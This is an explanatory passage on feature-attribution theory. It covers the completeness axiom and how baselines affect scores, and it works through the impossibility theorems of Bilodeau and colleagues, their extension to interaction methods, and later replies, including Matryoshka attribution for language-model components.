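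Some interpretability researchers doubt that attributions should have a fixed total. For $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, resetting either feature to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the two removal effects sum to 2. Completeness requires the scores to sum to 1, so they cannot both equal the removal effects. The same doubt applies to the Shapley value and to dividing responsibility for a joint decision. Skeptics also see little reason for IG to include the model's slope near the baseline in its average. Defenders reply that attributions need to be normalized, because a score is hardly an attribution without some bound on the total.

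A share needs a total, as the defenders say, but a score can have a unit without being a share. Each removal effect is a difference in output, and removal effects can reveal differences between models that complete first-order scores miss. Compare $x_1x_2$, which computes AND, with $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$, which computes OR. At $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, IG gives each feature $1/2$ in both models. The removal effects are $(1,1)$ for AND and $(0,0)$ for OR, because either feature alone keeps the output of OR at 1. Complete scores need an interaction term to show this difference, such as the pair's synergy, which is $1$ for AND and $-1$ for OR.

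*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) used this sign to classify word interactions in clinical notes. Once first-order scores identified the two trigger words, four model evaluations per pair were enough to find the correct sign in 98 to 100% of cases. The test uses only the synergy of the pair being tested, so it does not require a complete set of scores.

Completeness is also less useful when attributions are averaged over many inputs. For $f(x) = x$ with a zero baseline, the attributions at $1$ and $-1$ are $1$ and $-1$. Their average is zero, although the model depends entirely on this feature. Their root mean square is $1$, which reflects the feature's importance, but root mean squares generally do not sum across features to the average change in output.

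### The same total from different baselines

The choice of baseline can change the scores without changing their total. For $f = x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with the baseline $(c,0)$, the output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input for every $c$, so complete scores always sum to 1. The scores come from the terms of $f = cx_2 + yx_2$, where $y = x_1 - c$ is the change in $x_1$. The first term belongs to $x_2$ alone and equals $c$ at the input. The second is the product of the changes in both inputs and equals $1-c$.

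| Baseline | Synergies: $x_1$, $x_2$, pair | IH: $x_1$, $x_2$, pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | 0, 0, 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 1 |
| $(1/2,0)$ | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/8, 5/8, 1/4 | 1 |
| $(1,0)$ | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| $(2,0)$ | 0, 2, −1 | −1/4, 7/4, −1/2 | 1 |

The interaction is positive, zero or negative depending on the baseline, and both methods are complete for every baseline. From the baseline $(2,0)$, for example, raising $x_2$ to 1 adds 2 to the output. Lowering $x_1$ from 2 to 1 has no effect when $x_2$ is 0 but reduces the output by 1 when $x_2$ is 1, so the interaction is $-1$. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report the baseline along with the scores.

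### Axioms that conflict with completeness

Removing the baseline from the definition of completeness makes it incompatible with the null feature axiom. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) considers attributions that must sum to $f(x)$ itself. If a model always outputs the same number $c \neq 0$, it depends on no feature, so the null feature axiom (called "sensitivity" in the paper) gives every feature zero. The attributions then sum to zero instead of $c$. With a baseline, they must sum to the change in output between baseline and input, which is zero for a constant model.

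Taimeskhanov and Garreau also show that completeness, linearity and the null feature axiom conflict with a strong form of symmetry. Unlike IG's symmetry axiom, the strong form requires equal attributions for two interchangeable features even when their values differ. For $x_1 + x_2$ at $(3,1)$ with a zero baseline, the first three axioms give $(3,1)$, while strong symmetry and completeness require $(2,2)$. The example is a better argument against strong symmetry than against completeness, since the first feature contributed more.

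A third conflict is harder to dismiss. Completeness can conflict with the requirement that a feature's attribution be zero whenever small changes in that feature near the input leave the output unchanged. Suppose the output jumps from 0 to 1 when $x_1$ passes zero, and $x_1$ is well below zero at the baseline and well above zero at the input. The output is flat near the input, so every attribution must be zero, but completeness requires the attributions to sum to 1. Complete attributions describe the output's difference from the baseline, which may give no information about how the output behaves near the input.

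Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that completeness and the null feature axiom are "overly restrictive" and keep only linearity. In one version of their framework, a feature's score is the average output when that feature keeps its input value and the others vary uniformly between 0 and 1. For $f = x_1$ at $(1,1)$, the scores are $1$ and $1/2$, so the second feature gets a positive score although the output does not depend on it. This is a serious drawback of the added flexibility.

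### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves a theorem about the gap between baseline comparisons and local questions. In the theorem's setting, a user wants to know which of two ways a model behaves when feature $j$ moves by at most $\delta$ from its input value. The user sees only the attributions and may apply any decision rule to them, including a randomized one.

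The rule's specificity is its lowest probability of accepting the first hypothesis across all models that fit that hypothesis. Its sensitivity is its lowest probability of rejecting the first hypothesis across all models that fit the second. Flipping a coin, fair or biased, without looking at the model gives a specificity and sensitivity that sum to 1. According to the theorem, no rule based on complete and linear attributions can exceed this sum.

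The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary around its input value and the baseline has some probability of lying outside that neighborhood. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behavior under test with piecewise linear behavior elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition when the local behavior is piecewise linear. An attribution method is "linear" here only in the sense that, when a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

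A pair of one-feature models shows how the proof works. Let the baseline be 0, the input 1 and $\delta = 0.1$.

1. The first model is $f(x) = x$.
2. The second model rises in a straight line from 0 at $x=0$ to 1.1 at $x=0.9$, then falls with slope $-1$, so it also equals 1 at the input.
3. By completeness, the feature's attribution is $1 - 0 = 1$ in both models.
4. Any rule therefore rejects the first hypothesis with the same probability $p$ in both cases. Specificity is at most $1-p$ and sensitivity at most $p$, so they sum to at most 1.

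Near the input, the first model rises and the second falls. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that we can build such models for any local behavior and any attribution value. With several features, linearity lets us apply the same construction to one feature and keep the others separate.

The theorem applies to two common uses of attributions. In algorithmic recourse, someone asks whether to raise or lower a feature, such as their income, to improve a prediction. In the search for spurious features, a developer asks whether the output responds to something irrelevant, such as a watermark on an X-ray. In both cases, attributions alone cannot guarantee a better answer than guessing.

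The failure arises because IG scores depend on the model's behavior far from the input. Two models that behave differently near the input can therefore have the same scores if their behavior farther away offsets the difference. Dropping completeness would not solve this problem, because doubling every IG score breaks completeness but leaves the information in the scores unchanged.

These are worst-case results, and real networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues also study the average case for the models $ax^n - x$ at $x=1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. When the average of $x^n$ over the baselines is between $1/2$ and $1$, the attribution and the local slope have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time. The printed proof also requires the baselines to average zero, a condition missing from the proposition.

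Their experiments used networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. IG did about as well as random guessing on almost every task, and so did SHAP, a widely used version of the Shapley value that averages over baselines from the data. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

Part of the recourse result comes from the decision rule. Bilodeau and colleagues centered the tabular features at zero and treated larger attributions as evidence that raising the feature raises the output. But for $f=x$ with a zero baseline, IG equals $x$, which is negative for every below-average value even though the output always rises with $x$. Dividing each attribution by the feature's change from baseline would correct this. Using the feature's minimum as the baseline also removes the problem, and IG generally did better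 with that baseline. The theorem is unaffected because it covers every decision rule.

### Does the argument extend to interactions?

For questions about a single feature, the theorem also applies to second-order methods that are linear, totally complete and satisfy the null feature axiom. IH, the Taylor-remainder method and the synergies of a two-feature model meet these conditions. In a model that is a sum of functions of single features, every pair scores zero by the null feature axiom, so completeness requires the method to assign each function's change in output to the main effect of its feature. The models in the proof are sums of this kind, so if their first-order attributions match, their second-order scores match too.

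Questions about interactions near the input need a separate argument. Bilodeau and colleagues do extend their theorem to groups of features, but only for local behavior without interactions. For specific second-order methods, a polynomial is enough to show a failure. Take

$$f = x_1x_2 - 6x_1^2x_2^2 + 5x_1^3x_2^3$$

at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline. The coefficients sum to zero, so the output does not change. IH divides each term into four equal parts, so every entry of its matrix is zero. All synergies are zero too, because $f$ is zero whenever either feature is. The Taylor-remainder method gives the pair the whole first term, $2/3$ of the second and $3/5$ of the third, for a total of $1 - 4 + 3 = 0$, and its main effects are also zero.

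The model $-f$ gets the same scores, all zero. The mixed second derivative at the input is $22$ for $f$ and $-22$ for $-f$, and it keeps its sign as long as both features stay above 0.7. If the class of possible models contains both polynomials, no rule based on these scores can predict the sign of the local interaction better than guessing. This proves the impossibility for three methods and one task.

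A theorem covering every complete and linear second-order method would be false. Completeness does not fix the interaction scores, so we can set each off-diagonal score to $\Delta_i\Delta_jf_{ij}(x)$, using the mixed derivative at the input, and assign the remainder to the main effects. For smooth models this method is linear and row complete. Dividing the score by the known product $\Delta_i\Delta_j$ always gives the exact local interaction, although the method, like the Hessian, ignores interactions away from $x$.

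How often second-order scores mislead users of trained networks is unknown. Bilodeau and colleagues tested only first-order methods, and the polynomial above was constructed to make the scores fail.

### Replies and extensions since 2025

Later papers sometimes overstate the theorem. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, write that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but IG satisfies both. The paper's own impossibility result uses "complete" differently, to describe a ranking that places every feature above or below every other. It proves that when features are strongly correlated, no such ranking can be both faithful to each model and stable when the model is retrained. This result does not depend on what the scores sum to.

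In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) give the user more information than Bilodeau and colleagues do. The user knows the model's prediction at the input and the class of functions the model belongs to. An explanation is informative if it narrows down the predictions the model could make on a random sample of other inputs.

By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. SHAP values depend only on the average output and on outputs at points that share at least one feature value with the input. In a deep tree, predictions at any finite sample of other points can change without affecting the average or those outputs. SHAP becomes informative when the depth has a limit $K$, because the tree then has at most $2^K$ different outputs and its predictions cannot change as freely.

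The negative result holds even for sums of deep trees that each use one feature. These models have no interactions, and SHAP correctly gives each feature the difference between its tree's output and that tree's average. So even a complete and correct division of the output may give no information about the model's predictions for other inputs.

Incomplete methods have the same problem. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions, even if the functions' steepness is limited. Gradients become informative if there is also a limit on how fast they can change. This qualifies Bilodeau and colleagues' claim that the gradient can always detect whether a model responds to sufficiently small changes in a feature. Their proposition fixes the size of the change before choosing the model, so a model can have zero gradient at the input and still rise steeply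 within that distance. The proposition needs a limit on how fast the gradient changes.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task, then choosing a method that solves it directly. For spurious features, that method can simply be evaluating the model at many nearby points. With ten features and a limit on the model's steepness, they calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect over 90% of cases in which the output changes by more than 1%, without false alarms.

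*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) applies the same advice to the internal components of language models. The method learns a ranking by repeatedly choosing a random number $k$, keeping roughly the $k$ highest-scoring components active, and replacing the others with their values from a contrasting input. It then adjusts the scores so that the model better preserves its original behavior. It scored 5.6 on a public benchmark for locating the components responsible for a behavior, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

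After one step of plain gradient descent, the method's expected scores are IG scores plus a common constant, with a weighting along the path that depends on how often each $k$ occurs. Further training improves the ranking for the chosen task. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so Arora and colleagues do not need the scores to sum to a fixed total.
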